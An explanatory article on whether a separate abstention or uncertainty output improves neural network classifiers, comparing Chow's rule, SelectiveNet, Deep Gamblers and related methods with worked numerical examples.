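# Whether a Separate Uncertainty or Abstention Output Helps a Neural Network That Interpolates Between Its Training Examples

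## What a separate uncertainty output is, and what it means for a network to interpolate

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples that people have labelled. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to a class, even an input that belongs to none of them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces work on classifiers that can decline to answer back to 1970. A common neural network design adds an output, separate from the class scores, to indicate that the network is uncertain or that the input has no valid answer.

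Researchers disagree about whether a separate uncertainty output adds anything. It learns from the same data as the class scores and usually uses the same internal features, and its value for a new input comes from the training examples in the same way. It could therefore be wrong on the same inputs as the class scores.

### From an input to a class score

In a network that classifies photographs as cat or dog, the early layers turn a photograph's pixels into a list of numbers called features (512 of them in ResNet-18, a common image network). The last layer combines the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as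 softmax(c(e(x))), where x is the input, e is the layers that extract features and c is the layer that produces logits. Logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog give exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(0)), or about 0.88, for cat and 0.12 for dog.

The larger of the two numbers, 0.88, is the softmax response, and it serves as the network's confidence. With two classes it can't fall below 0.5, because the two numbers add up to one. It also depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 12 and 10 give the same 0.88 as logits of −8 and −10, even though the low pair might mean the picture resembles neither animal.

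A head is a small set of output layers attached to the shared features. The base network is the network with its class scores but without any extra output. Designers usually extend it with either an abstention class or a selection head. An abstention class adds a third logit beside those for cat and dog. If that logit is 1 in the example above, softmax gives 0.67 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.24 for the abstention class. A selection head reads the features and outputs a single number between 0 and 1. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), the main design with a selection head, the network answers only when that number exceeds 0.5.

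Both designs are what Hendrickx and colleagues call "integrated", meaning that the rejector and the predictor belong to one model and affect each other during training. A threshold on the softmax response is a "dependent" rejector because it uses the predictor's output. A "separated" rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor and uses no information from it.

### Likely errors, unfamiliar inputs and undefined inputs

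Suppose the cat-dog network receives a blurred photograph of a cat, a photograph of an aeroplane, and a blank frame from a camera with its lens cap on. The blurred cat has a correct answer, and the training set may well contain similar photographs, but the network might still answer "dog". The useful flag here is a warning of a likely error on a familiar input. The aeroplane is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a source the training data never covered, and the useful flag is a warning that the input is unfamiliar. The blank frame is an undefined input, meaning that it has no correct answer, and adding blank frames to the training set would not give it one.

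These categories overlap. A picture of an aeroplane also has no correct answer when the only choices are cat and dog. A cartoon cat is unfamiliar to a network trained only on photographs, but it does have a correct answer. Li and colleagues call a change that preserves the label, like the cartoon, a covariate shift, and the arrival of a new class, like the aeroplane, a semantic shift. An output that flagged everything unfamiliar would reject the cartoon cat unnecessarily.

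Much of the literature uses only two categories. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treats errors and unfamiliar inputs as two related problems and scores both with the softmax response. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model can't recover the right relation between input and label, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training examples. They count outliers from broken sensors as novelties, and a blank frame would also be one. This classification works while blank frames are rare, but if a camera produces them every night, they will soon be familiar.

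Uncertainty outputs also differ in the kind of uncertainty they estimate. Label uncertainty is uncertainty about which known class is right, and a blurred photograph can cause a lot of it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge rather than noise in the labels, and more data can reduce it. The probability that an input has no answer is separate from both.

### Answering with an option to abstain

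The standard formal description combines a prediction function f, which maps an input to a class, with a selection function g, which maps the input to 1 (answer) or 0 (abstain). *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in practice, g is 1 when a confidence score is above a threshold τ. This score can be the softmax response, the value of a selection head, or one minus the probability of the abstention class. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to identifying molecules, suggests keeping an abstaining network's prediction as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert.

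Coverage is the share of inputs on which the network answers, and selective error is the error rate on those inputs. The table below gives invented results for ten images, sorted by softmax response. Any answer to the aeroplane or the blank frame counts as an error.

| Image | Answer | Softmax response | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | cat | 0.99 | yes |
| Aeroplane | dog | 0.97 | no |
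| Dog on grass | dog | 0.96 | yes |
| Dog indoors | dog | 0.93 | yes |
| Sleeping cat | cat | 0.90 | yes |
| Kitten | cat | 0.84 | yes |
| Small fluffy dog | cat | 0.78 | no |
| Cat in shade | cat | 0.71 | yes |
| Blurred cat | dog | 0.58 | no |
| Blank frame | cat | 0.52 | no |

If the network answers all ten, coverage is 100% and selective error is 40%. With a threshold of 0.80 it answers six and gets one wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective error is about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves three answers. Coverage drops to 30% and selective error rises to 33%, because the three answers removed were all correct and the wrong answer for the aeroplane remains. A stricter threshold lowers selective error only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than correct ones.

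Practitioners choose τ on a separate set of labelled inputs. For 60% coverage, they set τ to the score that 40% of those inputs fall below. They can instead fix the highest error they will tolerate and choose the τ that gives the greatest coverage within that limit. Plotting selective error against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, and *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the area under that curve as a summary that doesn't depend on any one threshold.

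AUROC, another such summary, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For the eight pictures of cats and dogs, the positive cases are the six correct answers and the negative cases are the two errors, which makes twelve pairs. The blurred cat scores below all six correct answers. The fluffy dog scores below five of them but above the cat in shade. The score therefore orders eleven of the twelve pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92.

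The same scores can also be used to separate the eight familiar pictures from the aeroplane and the blank frame. All eight familiar pictures score above the blank frame, but only the clear cat scores above the aeroplane, so the familiar picture scores higher in 9 of the 16 pairs, an AUROC of 0.56. The score is excellent for catching errors on cats and dogs but close to useless for catching unfamiliar inputs, so an AUROC means little unless the reader knows which cases were positive and which were negative.

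Real networks may not follow the order of difficulty in this toy example. According to *OpenMix* (2023), they are typically more confident on familiar inputs that they misclassify than on inputs from a different distribution, which makes these errors harder to detect. Researchers have developed separate methods for detecting errors and out-of-distribution inputs, but *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues for treating both as one task, "unknown detection". AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every number in the table would leave both results unchanged. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

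### Two senses of interpolation

In deep learning theory, interpolation often means fitting the training data perfectly. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines an interpolating network as one that matches the target function at every training point. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) uses the word for fitting data exactly, even when some labels are wrong.

Any output that has to learn from the network's mistakes is hard to train when the network fits its training data perfectly, because the training set then contains no mistakes. If the network classifies every training photograph correctly, even a blurred one of a cat, an extra output trained to predict "right" or "wrong" would have the target "right" for every image.

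In the everyday sense, to interpolate is to fill in between examples. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. Suppose the true function is x² and the network passes exactly through the points at x = 0 and x = 1, with a straight piece between them. At x = 0.5 the network gives 0.5, while the true value is 0.25, so it is off by 0.25 even though it fits both ends perfectly. In general, for a gap of width h, the error of the straight piece can reach h²/8 times the largest second derivative of the true function, which here is 1/8 × 2 = 0.25.

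More training data helps mostly by putting the bends in better places. When Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve hidden units to fit x², increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12.

Interpolation is a problem for an extra output because the output's values between training examples depend on its values at those examples. If every training photograph has the target "answer", a new image, even a blank frame, will tend to get a value near "answer" unless something else in the data or the design lowers it.

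Simplicial interpolation, a method Belkin discusses, interpolates in both senses. In two dimensions it joins the training points into triangles. The function equals the training label exactly at each corner and blends the three corner values linearly inside the triangle. In d dimensions, the triangles become shapes called simplices. If one corner has the wrong label in Belkin's example, the prediction is wrong in only 1/2^d of the simplex's volume, which is half in one dimension and less than a thousandth in ten. A network can thus fit wrong labels exactly and, in high dimensions, still be right almost everywhere between the training points.

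In geometry, a new point lies between the examples if it falls inside their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that this almost never happens with high-dimensional data. It cites a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of examples must exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d before new points can be expected to fall inside the hull. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. The paper reports a similar result for learned features. With just 30 of the 512 features of a trained ResNet-18, only about 1% of the test images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, fell inside the hull of the training images.

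A flag for inputs outside the hull would therefore reject almost every ordinary test photograph. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) points out that the training set has the same hull whether or not the network fits it, so a perfect fit doesn't determine whether a new input lies inside. In the looser sense, which is the useful one here, a network interpolates when it fills in its output for a new input smoothly from the outputs it learned at nearby training examples, regardless of the hull.

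Distance from the training data still matters. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a sine curve whose training points run from 0 to 10, with a gap between 4 and 6. Many different functions fit those points, and the spread among them measures epistemic uncertainty. Inside the gap, the spread is largest in the middle but stays limited because every function must pass through the points at 4 and 6. Below 0 and above 10, there are no training points to constrain the functions, and the spread can grow until it covers the whole range of outputs.

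### Where the extra output gets its training signal

Since the extra output can only reflect what shaped it, its source of information matters more than its name. There are four possibilities.

- Ordinary labels alone. The loss function, the quantity that training reduces, includes some reward for declining hard inputs. No training image belongs to the abstention class. SelectiveNet works this way, as does Deep Gamblers, a 2019 method with an abstention class.
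- The network's own errors. A loss predictor learns how large the base network's error will be on an input. ConfidNet, which Pugnana and colleagues include in their comparison, has a closely related target: the score that the base network gives to the true class. If the network gives a training cat a score of 0.3 for "cat", the target is 0.3.
- Examples labelled unknown. Designers collect aeroplanes, furniture and blank frames and put them in an extra "neither" class. Or they use outlier exposure, which trains the ordinary class scores towards an even split on such images.
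- A fixed design that needs no labels of what is unknown. The output follows a formula, such as the distance between the features of a new image and those of the training images.

Designers sometimes use one kind of example in place of another. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) adjusts its detector using misclassified familiar images instead of unfamiliar ones, which avoids having to collect unfamiliar images. Whether the substitute is good enough depends on what the uncertainty output is meant to flag. A dataset of labeled cats and dogs carries information about which cats look like dogs, but it contains no images without a correct answer.

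### Three views of the extra output

Supporters of a separate output, such as the one in *SelectiveNet*, hold that training selection and prediction together gives fewer errors at a given coverage than thresholding an ordinary classifier's scores. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Better Selective Classification* that the classifier's own scores select better, and that methods with an extra output perform well because their classifier generalises better. A third view, based largely on arguments from Li and colleagues, is that training a network only on cats and dogs does not require it to learn the features that distinguish an aeroplane, so class scores and extra outputs that interpolate from the features it does learn will fail on the same inputs.

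## The case for giving the network a separate output

### Claiming only the region near the examples

Suppose the cat-dog network reduced each photograph to one number between 0 and 100, with all the training cats between 10 and 15 and all the training dogs between 30 and 35. A boundary at 22 sorts the training set perfectly, but it also classifies an input at 95 as a dog. Alex Turner's post *Ambiguity Detection* (2018) and its longer successor, *Open-Category Classification*, argue that a classifier should assign its known labels only within a small region around its examples and answer "unknown" everywhere else. Both posts begin with a passage from a talk on AI alignment, which says that a classifier shown five burritos should mark out a region that contains them, excludes everything else and "covers as little area as possible", while leaving room for a new burrito.

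Turner proposes adding two penalties to the prediction error. One grows with the share of the input space assigned to known classes, and the other with the complexity of the classifier. On the number line, assigning 8 to 17 to cats and 28 to 37 to dogs takes up 18% of the space, while the single boundary divides all of it between the two classes. The complexity penalty stops the region from shrinking to a contorted shape around the individual training points. A reader pointed out in a comment that the first penalty must be added to the prediction error, not multiplied by it, because otherwise a classifier could reach zero loss by calling everything unknown.

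The volume is hard to measure. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images. For a decision tree, the occupied share follows from its rules, but neural networks have no such shortcut. *Open-Category Classification* suggests measuring volume in the space of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short lists of numbers. *Ambiguity Detection* had raised the concern that this space might not represent unfamiliar inputs properly. Neither post reports an experiment.

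The posts share a goal with the extra-output designs below but use a different method. They argue against training "unknown" as a class because such a class isn't compact, and they recommend a volume penalty over training a classifier to abstain. The designs learn from ordinary labels and mostly have the narrower aim of finding inputs that the network is likely to get wrong.

### Why a threshold can reject the wrong inputs

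Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri made the main theoretical argument for a separate function in *Learning with Rejection* (2016). Their learner has a predictor h, whose sign gives the label (+1 or −1), and a rejection function r, which declines the input when r(x) ≤ 0. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, c for a rejection, and 0 for a right answer. The value of c must lie between 0 and 1/2. If c were 0, the learner would reject everything, and if c were 1/2 or more, a random guess would have an expected loss no higher than that of a rejection.

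If the learner knew the true probability of each label, it would not need a second function. Its chance of error on an input would be one minus the probability of the more likely label, so it should reject whenever that label's probability is at most 1 − c. With c = 0.2, this is a confidence threshold of 0.8.

Real predictors come from a limited family, and their confidence can be high in the wrong places. Cortes and colleagues illustrate this with predictors on a line, h(x) = x − θ, whose confidence is the distance from the boundary θ. To put numbers on their example, suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Below 4, half the labels are + and half are −, at random; from 4 to 6 all are −, and above 6 all are +. The best boundary, θ = 6, misclassifies half of the inputs below 4, or 20% of all inputs. If each rejection counts as c = 0.2 of an error, the function r(x) = x − 4 rejects the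 noisy 40% for an average loss of 0.08 and leaves no errors.

No threshold on this predictor's confidence brings the average loss below 0.20. The noisy inputs lie at least 2 away from the boundary, so the predictor is more confident about them than about inputs at 5 or 7, which it always gets right. Rejecting everything within 2 of the boundary discards 40% of the inputs, all of them answered correctly, and raises the average loss from 0.20 to 0.28. Moving the boundary to 3 and rejecting everything within 3 of it lowers the loss to 0.12, the lowest loss that a threshold achieves in this family, but still 50% more than 0.08.

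The gap exists because the predictor is too rigid to output a probability of 0.5 for every input below 4. If it could, a threshold would work again. Deep networks are far more flexible than x − θ, so the strength of the argument for them depends on how closely their class scores follow the true probabilities. Adding a second function also weakens the guarantee for new inputs. In the bound that Cortes and colleagues prove, the amount by which the loss on new inputs can exceed the loss on the training data grows with the richness of both families of functions.

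Minimising the number of errors and rejections directly is computationally hard, so they minimise an upper bound on the cost instead:

max(1 + ½(r(x) − y·h(x)), c(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0)

Here y is the true label. When h is badly wrong, the first term is the largest, and lowering r reduces it. When h is right by a wide margin, the second term is the largest, and raising r reduces it.

Cortes and colleagues tested this on seven small datasets with kernel methods, which are not neural networks. With c = 0.25, the separate function had a lower average loss than a leading confidence-based method on six datasets, and the difference was significant on five. On a dataset called "skin", its loss was 0.043, against 0.158 for the confidence-based method. When they adjusted the confidence-based method's threshold to reject the same share of inputs, its error on the rest was 13.5%, against 3.0% for the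 separate function. The exception was "liver", where the separate function rejected 98% of the inputs and had a loss of 0.248, about the same as rejecting everything. The same researchers extended the idea to boosting, which combines many simple rules, in *Boosting with Abstention* (2016), and again reported better results than two confidence-based algorithms.

### Training selection and prediction together

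*SelectiveNet* applies joint learning to deep networks. It compares the problem to an exam with ten questions, each on a different topic, from which students must choose five to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten. Similarly, a network should not use capacity on inputs it will decline.

The network has three heads: the prediction head f, the selection head g and an auxiliary head, which classifies every input and has a role only during training. The main part of the loss is the average prediction loss, weighted by g:

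selective loss = Σ g(xᵢ)·ℓᵢ / Σ g(xᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the prediction loss on example i. The network could make this small by declining nearly everything, so the designers add a penalty of 32 × max(0, T − average g)², where T is the target coverage.

If four images have prediction losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and g is 1 for all four, the selective loss is 0.65. Setting g to 0 for the last image lowers the selective loss to 0.20 and coverage to 0.75. With a coverage target of T = 0.8, this adds a penalty of 0.08, for a total of 0.28. Declining the third image as well lowers the selective loss only to 0.15 but raises the penalty to 2.88. In general, the selective loss pushes g down on examples with a loss above the current weighted average and up on those below it. The penalty pushes every g up when coverage is below the target.

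The auxiliary head has an ordinary loss over all the examples, which makes up half of the total loss. The designers explain that without this head, the network would concentrate on part of the training set before it had learned accurate features, and would tend to overfit to the wrong part.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images, SelectiveNet had a selective error of 2.43% at 90% coverage, against 2.89% for softmax response on an ordinary network. That is about 219 errors instead of 260. At 70% coverage the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%, or about 22 errors instead of 29. On a cats-and-dogs dataset at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet roughly halved the error, from 0.68% to 0.35%. On SVHN, a collection of house-number images, it showed no gain at 95% coverage and a modest gain at lower coverage.

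In a two-dimensional map of the ordinary network's learned features, even the rejected images fell into fairly distinct class clusters. In SelectiveNet's map, rejected aeroplanes, ships and birds were mixed together, mostly in one central cluster. This fits the exam analogy, since SelectiveNet seems to learn less about how to distinguish the images it declines. However, a map of one trained network is weak evidence about why the error fell.

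### Abstention as an extra class

*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats classification as a bet on a horse race. A gambler divides a stake among the classes and may hold some back. The bet on the correct class pays o times its size, the other bets lose, and the gambler keeps the reserve. If the network gives probability p_y to the labelled class and p_a to the abstention class, the gambler finishes with o·p_y + p_a times the original stake. The loss is the negative logarithm of that multiple.

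In the earlier cat-dog example, the network outputs 0.67 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.24 for abstention, with o at 1.5. The gambler finishes with about 1.24 if the label is "cat" and only about 0.38 if it is "dog". Because of the slope of the loss, training raises the abstention logit when the gambler finishes with less than the starting amount of 1, and lowers it when the gambler finishes with more.

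Liu and colleagues prove that o matters only between 1 and the number of classes. The gambler should always bet everything above that range and never bet below it. Even within that range, training on CIFAR-10 with o below 6.3 produced a network that always abstained, unless the researchers first trained it with the ordinary loss for 100 passes through the data.

In theory, the abstention value adds little to the class probabilities. With two classes and o = 1.5, a gambler who knows that the likelier class has probability p should hold back 3(1 − p), up to a maximum of 1. That is 0.3 when p is 0.9, and 1 when p is two-thirds or less. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best rejection score follows from the predicted probabilities without any training. They argue that their loss helps mainly by separating the hidden features more cleanly. If so, the extra class is useful mainly for training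 the network.

On SVHN, Deep Gamblers had a slightly higher reported error rate than the ordinary network at full coverage (3.24% against 3.21%) but a lower one at 90% coverage (0.76% against 0.89%). This suggests that the gain came at least partly from better selection of which inputs to answer. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was already lower at full coverage, so the gain there is harder to attribute to better selection.

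In one demonstration with unfamiliar inputs, the researchers trained a small network on two overlapping clusters of points centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then added a new cluster at (5, −5) to the test set. Deep Gamblers rejected the new cluster about as readily as the points on the boundary between the classes, while a score based on the entropy, or spread, of the class probabilities rejected it only after most of the other points. However, (5, −5) lies on the line that best separates the two training clusters. A new cluster at (5, 5), far from that line, would have been a harder test.

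Researchers still use the method for comparison. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a version that accepts an answer when *o* times the largest class probability exceeds the abstention probability.

The gambler's loss never tells the network how much to abstain on a particular image. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, supply such a target from the network's own past predictions. Each training image has a running value t for its labelled class, which starts at 1. After an initial period, every pass through the data replaces t with 0.9t + 0.1p_y. If the network kept giving a training cat a probability of 0.3 for "cat", t would fall to 0.93 after one update and to about 0.54 after ten. The loss is

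−[t·log p_y + (1 − t)·log p_a]

which, for a fixed t, is smallest when p_y = t and p_a = 1 − t. The abstention class thus learns how doubtful the network has been about each image over time.

Huang and colleagues reported that their method had up to 50% lower error than earlier methods. On cat and dog images at 80% coverage, its error rate was 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for SelectiveNet and 0.46% for Deep Gamblers. Those rates amount to about 6, 14 and 18 errors in 4,000 answered images. The table gives the published error rates on CIFAR-10, in percent.

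| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The two later papers copied the earlier results instead of rerunning the methods, and their classifiers were better even at full coverage, with no abstentions. Feng and colleagues then retested the methods to separate the effect of better selection from that of better classification.

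### Learning which labels to distrust

The Deep Abstaining Classifier has a different purpose. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, wanted a network that could decline training examples with unreliable labels. Their loss is

(1 − p_a) × (−log(p_y/(1 − p_a))) + α·log(1/(1 − p_a))

The first part is the usual classification loss, computed after removing the abstention class and rescaling the other probabilities, and its weight shrinks as abstention grows. The second part penalizes abstention, with a strength set by α. Training raises the abstention logit when α is smaller than the first part. In the cat-dog example above, the first part is about 1.6 if the label is "dog" and about 0.1 if it is "cat". With α = 1, training would raise the abstention logit for "dog" and lower it for "cat".

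Thulasidasan and colleagues show that with a fixed α, the abstention rate drifts to either zero or one as training continues. They therefore train without abstention for a while, then start with a small α, so that the network declines all but the easiest examples, and raise it gradually. This keeps the network from abstaining on everything, but with enough training it can still memorise the bad labels and stop abstaining.

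In one experiment, researchers put a smudge on 10% of the training images and gave those images random labels. At its best point in training, the network abstained on almost exactly the smudged images in the test set. In a second experiment, they gave every training image of a monkey a random label. The network then abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set, while an ordinary network misclassified many of them with confidence above 0.9.

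This is good evidence that an extra output can learn something useful from ordinary labels if a visible feature marks the examples whose labels are unreliable. The abstention class could presumably learn to recognise blank frames in the same way if they were in the cat-dog training set with arbitrary labels. But its advantage over softmax response was small in the monkey experiment, and in the smudge experiment the two methods' risk-coverage curves were nearly the same.

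Larger gains came from cleaning the data. Thulasidasan and colleagues used the abstaining network to find suspect training images, deleted them and trained an ordinary network on the rest. With random labels on 60% of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.3%, close to the 88.9% they got by removing exactly the images with bad labels.

### A confidence output that pays for hints

DeVries and Taylor put the extra output outside the class scores in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*. They compare training to an exam in which a student can get hints in return for a small penalty. A separate branch outputs a confidence q between 0 and 1. During training, the procedure mixes the network's class probabilities with the correct answer, so the labelled class receives q·p_y + (1 − q). The loss is

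−log(q·p_y + 1 − q) − λ·log q

Lowering q reduces the first term, because more of the correct answer is mixed in, but increases the second. For a given p_y, the loss is smallest at q = λ/((1 + λ)(1 − p_y)), or at 1 if that is larger than 1. With λ = 0.1, the best confidence q is about 0.13 for an image whose labelled class gets a probability of 0.3, and about 0.91 for one whose labelled class gets 0.9.

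The method needed three adjustments. The confidence tended towards 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor vary λ during training to keep the average penalty near a fixed budget. The network also sometimes relied on hints instead of learning difficult boundaries, so they give hints on only half of the examples. Finally, the branch needs some misclassified training images to learn from, which they preserve by cropping, flipping and partly masking the images.

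The results concern unfamiliar inputs rather than likely errors. DeVries and Taylor trained networks on CIFAR-10 or SVHN and tested whether low confidence picked out images from other collections and random noise. They reported better results in almost all cases than softmax response and ODIN, a method that rescales the class scores and slightly alters each image before scoring it. They also changed each image slightly in the direction that raised the confidence q, because this raised q more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

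### Choosing a coverage and predicting numbers

A separate output can also be practical because it lets a network be trained for its coverage, the share of inputs it will answer. A hospital that can send 20% of its scans to a specialist might want a network trained to answer the other 80%, and SelectiveNet allows this. Its designers tested whether such training helps by adjusting each trained network's threshold to several coverages. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 70% had an error rate of 0.32%, compared with 0.51% for the one trained for 90%. At 80% coverage, however, the network trained for 90% did slightly better than the one trained for 80% (0.79% against 0.86%), with overlapping error margins. Matching the training to the coverage therefore clearly helps only when the two would otherwise be far apart.

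Training for a target coverage doesn't guarantee it, either. With a target of 75%, SelectiveNet answered 80% of the test images. A softmax threshold chosen on the training set did worse, answering 64%. SelectiveNet corrects this by choosing the threshold on a separate set of images. These need no labels, because coverage does not depend on whether the answers are right. With n such images, the coverage will be within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 images and 95% probability, that is about 4 percentage points. The same correction works for softmax response. A designer who wants several coverages must train several SelectiveNets or accept some mismatch between the training target and the coverage used. Deep Gamblers needs only one network, since its loss does not involve coverage.

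The practical case for a separate output is stronger in regression. A network that predicts a quantity, such as the strength of concrete, outputs one number without a softmax, so it has no ready-made confidence score to threshold. SelectiveNet can be adapted to regression by changing only the prediction head. The SelectiveNet paper compares it on 1,030 concrete samples with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and uses the variation among the answers as a measure of uncertainty. The mean squared error was 30.5 for SelectiveNet and 35.5 for dropout at 80% coverage, and 26.8 and 28.9 at 50%. At coverages below 90%, SelectiveNet's error was 7% to 17% lower. (The paper's text gives the improvement as 27% to 30%, but those figures are two of SelectiveNet's squared errors misread as percentages.) SelectiveNet also ran the network only once per sample,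 while dropout ran it 200 times.

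## The case that the network's own scores already say as much

If an ordinary classifier's class probabilities are right, a rule from 1970 shows how to avoid likely errors using only those probabilities, so a separate output adds nothing for that purpose. Real networks' probabilities are wrong, however. A theorem from 2025 shows that an extra output can predict such a network's loss better than the network's own scores do only by detecting mistakes in those scores, which a designer could then correct.

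### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by C. K. Chow, describes the best policy for a system that can decline to answer. As in the loss of Cortes and colleagues, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. Suppose that 88% of all photographs that look just like a given one show a cat and 12% show a dog. The average penalty is then 0.12 for answering "cat" and 0.88 for answering "dog", so the system should answer "cat" if c is 0.2 and abstain if c is 0.1.

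In general, answering with a class whose true probability is p_k costs 1 − p_k on average. The best answer is the most probable class, which costs 1 − p_max, so abstaining is cheaper when c < 1 − p_max, or

p_max < 1 − c

The decision on one input doesn't change the loss on any other, so minimizing the expected loss on each input also minimizes the average loss. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, says the threshold depends on both c and how common the classes are. But with these losses it depends only on c, because the probabilities for each input already reflect how common the classes are.

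The same score is also best for a fixed coverage. If a hospital wants answers on 80% of its scans, the selective error is the average of 1 − p_max over the answered scans, which is lowest when the system declines the 20% with the lowest p_max. With the true probabilities, one ranking therefore works for every coverage and every cost, so there would be no reason to train a separate SelectiveNet for each coverage.

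Chow's paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 makes the system decline another 1% of all inputs. Each of those inputs had a chance of error between 0.19 and 0.20, so the errors fall by about 0.2% of all inputs. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without any labels. The calculation works only if the probabilities are right, so a gap between the calculated and observed error rates means they are wrong.

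A system can follow Chow's rule without estimating exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that, with two classes and c = 0.2, the system need only establish whether the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between. This is a point in favour of a separate output, since learning one comparison may be easier than learning a probability. But this advantage holds only while c is fixed, because the comparisons for every possible c together determine p_max.

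### What an ideal abstention class would output

The gambler in Deep Gamblers divides a stake between the classes and a reserve, and a winning bet pays o times its size. Suppose there are two classes, o is between 1 and 2, and the more likely class has true probability p. The best reserve then depends only on p and o.

A gambler should never bet on both classes. Moving a small amount d from each bet to the reserve loses o·d from the winning bet and adds 2d to the reserve, so the gambler ends up richer by (2 − o)d whichever class wins. The whole bet should therefore go on the likelier class. If the reserve is a, the gambler finishes with o(1 − a) + a when that class wins and with a when it loses. The loss function rewards the average logarithm of the final amount:

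p·log(o − (o − 1)a) + (1 − p)·log a

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives (1 − p)/a = p(o − 1)/(o − (o − 1)a), and solving for a gives

a = o(1 − p)/(o − 1)

This is at most 1 when p is at least 1/o. For smaller p, the average logarithm keeps rising until a reaches 1, so the gambler holds back everything. With o = 1.5, the formula becomes the 3(1 − p) given earlier.

The reserve falls steadily as p rises above 1/o, so an ideal abstention class ranks those inputs exactly as p_max does. An ordinary network that minimized its usual loss would output p itself and give the same ranking. The gambler stops betting at p = 1/o, which is also Chow's threshold when the penalty for abstaining is c = 1 − 1/o, or one third when o = 1.5. Below that threshold, every input gets the same reserve of 1, so the abstention class contains less information than p.

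All this assumes that the network has learned the best output for every input, which would take unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. It also assumes that o is no more than 2. With more classes and a larger o, a gambler can profit from betting on several classes at once, and the reserve no longer depends only on p_max. The best single model that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had o = 2.2. At that payoff, if an image has a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog, the gambler does best by betting 0.6 on cat and 0.4 on dog, which leaves no reserve. An image with a 65% chance of being a cat and a 5% chance for each of seven other classes should get a reserve of 0.64. A network that abstains based on the reserve would decline the second image first, although it is more likely to be wrong about the first.

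In practice the two scores seem to agree closely. Liu and colleagues trained a small network with the gambler's loss on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared the images it would reject using its abstention class with those it would reject using softmax response. The two sets were almost identical. This is weak evidence at best, because it was a visual comparison of no more than 100 rejected images from an easy dataset.

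Feng and colleagues recommend discarding the abstention class's logit after training and recomputing softmax over the real classes. In theory, for p = 0.9 and o = 1.5, the ideal outputs are 0.7 for the likelier class, 0 for the other and 0.3 for the reserve. Removing the reserve changes the class outputs to 1 and 0, as it does for every other input on which the gambler bets, so they no longer rank these inputs by confidence. With two classes, the recommendation can therefore work only if training stops well short of the ideal outputs.

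### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule needs the true probabilities, but a network has only estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says the true probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) says they are especially hard to estimate with deep networks. The rigid predictor in the example from Cortes and colleagues was an extreme case of this problem.

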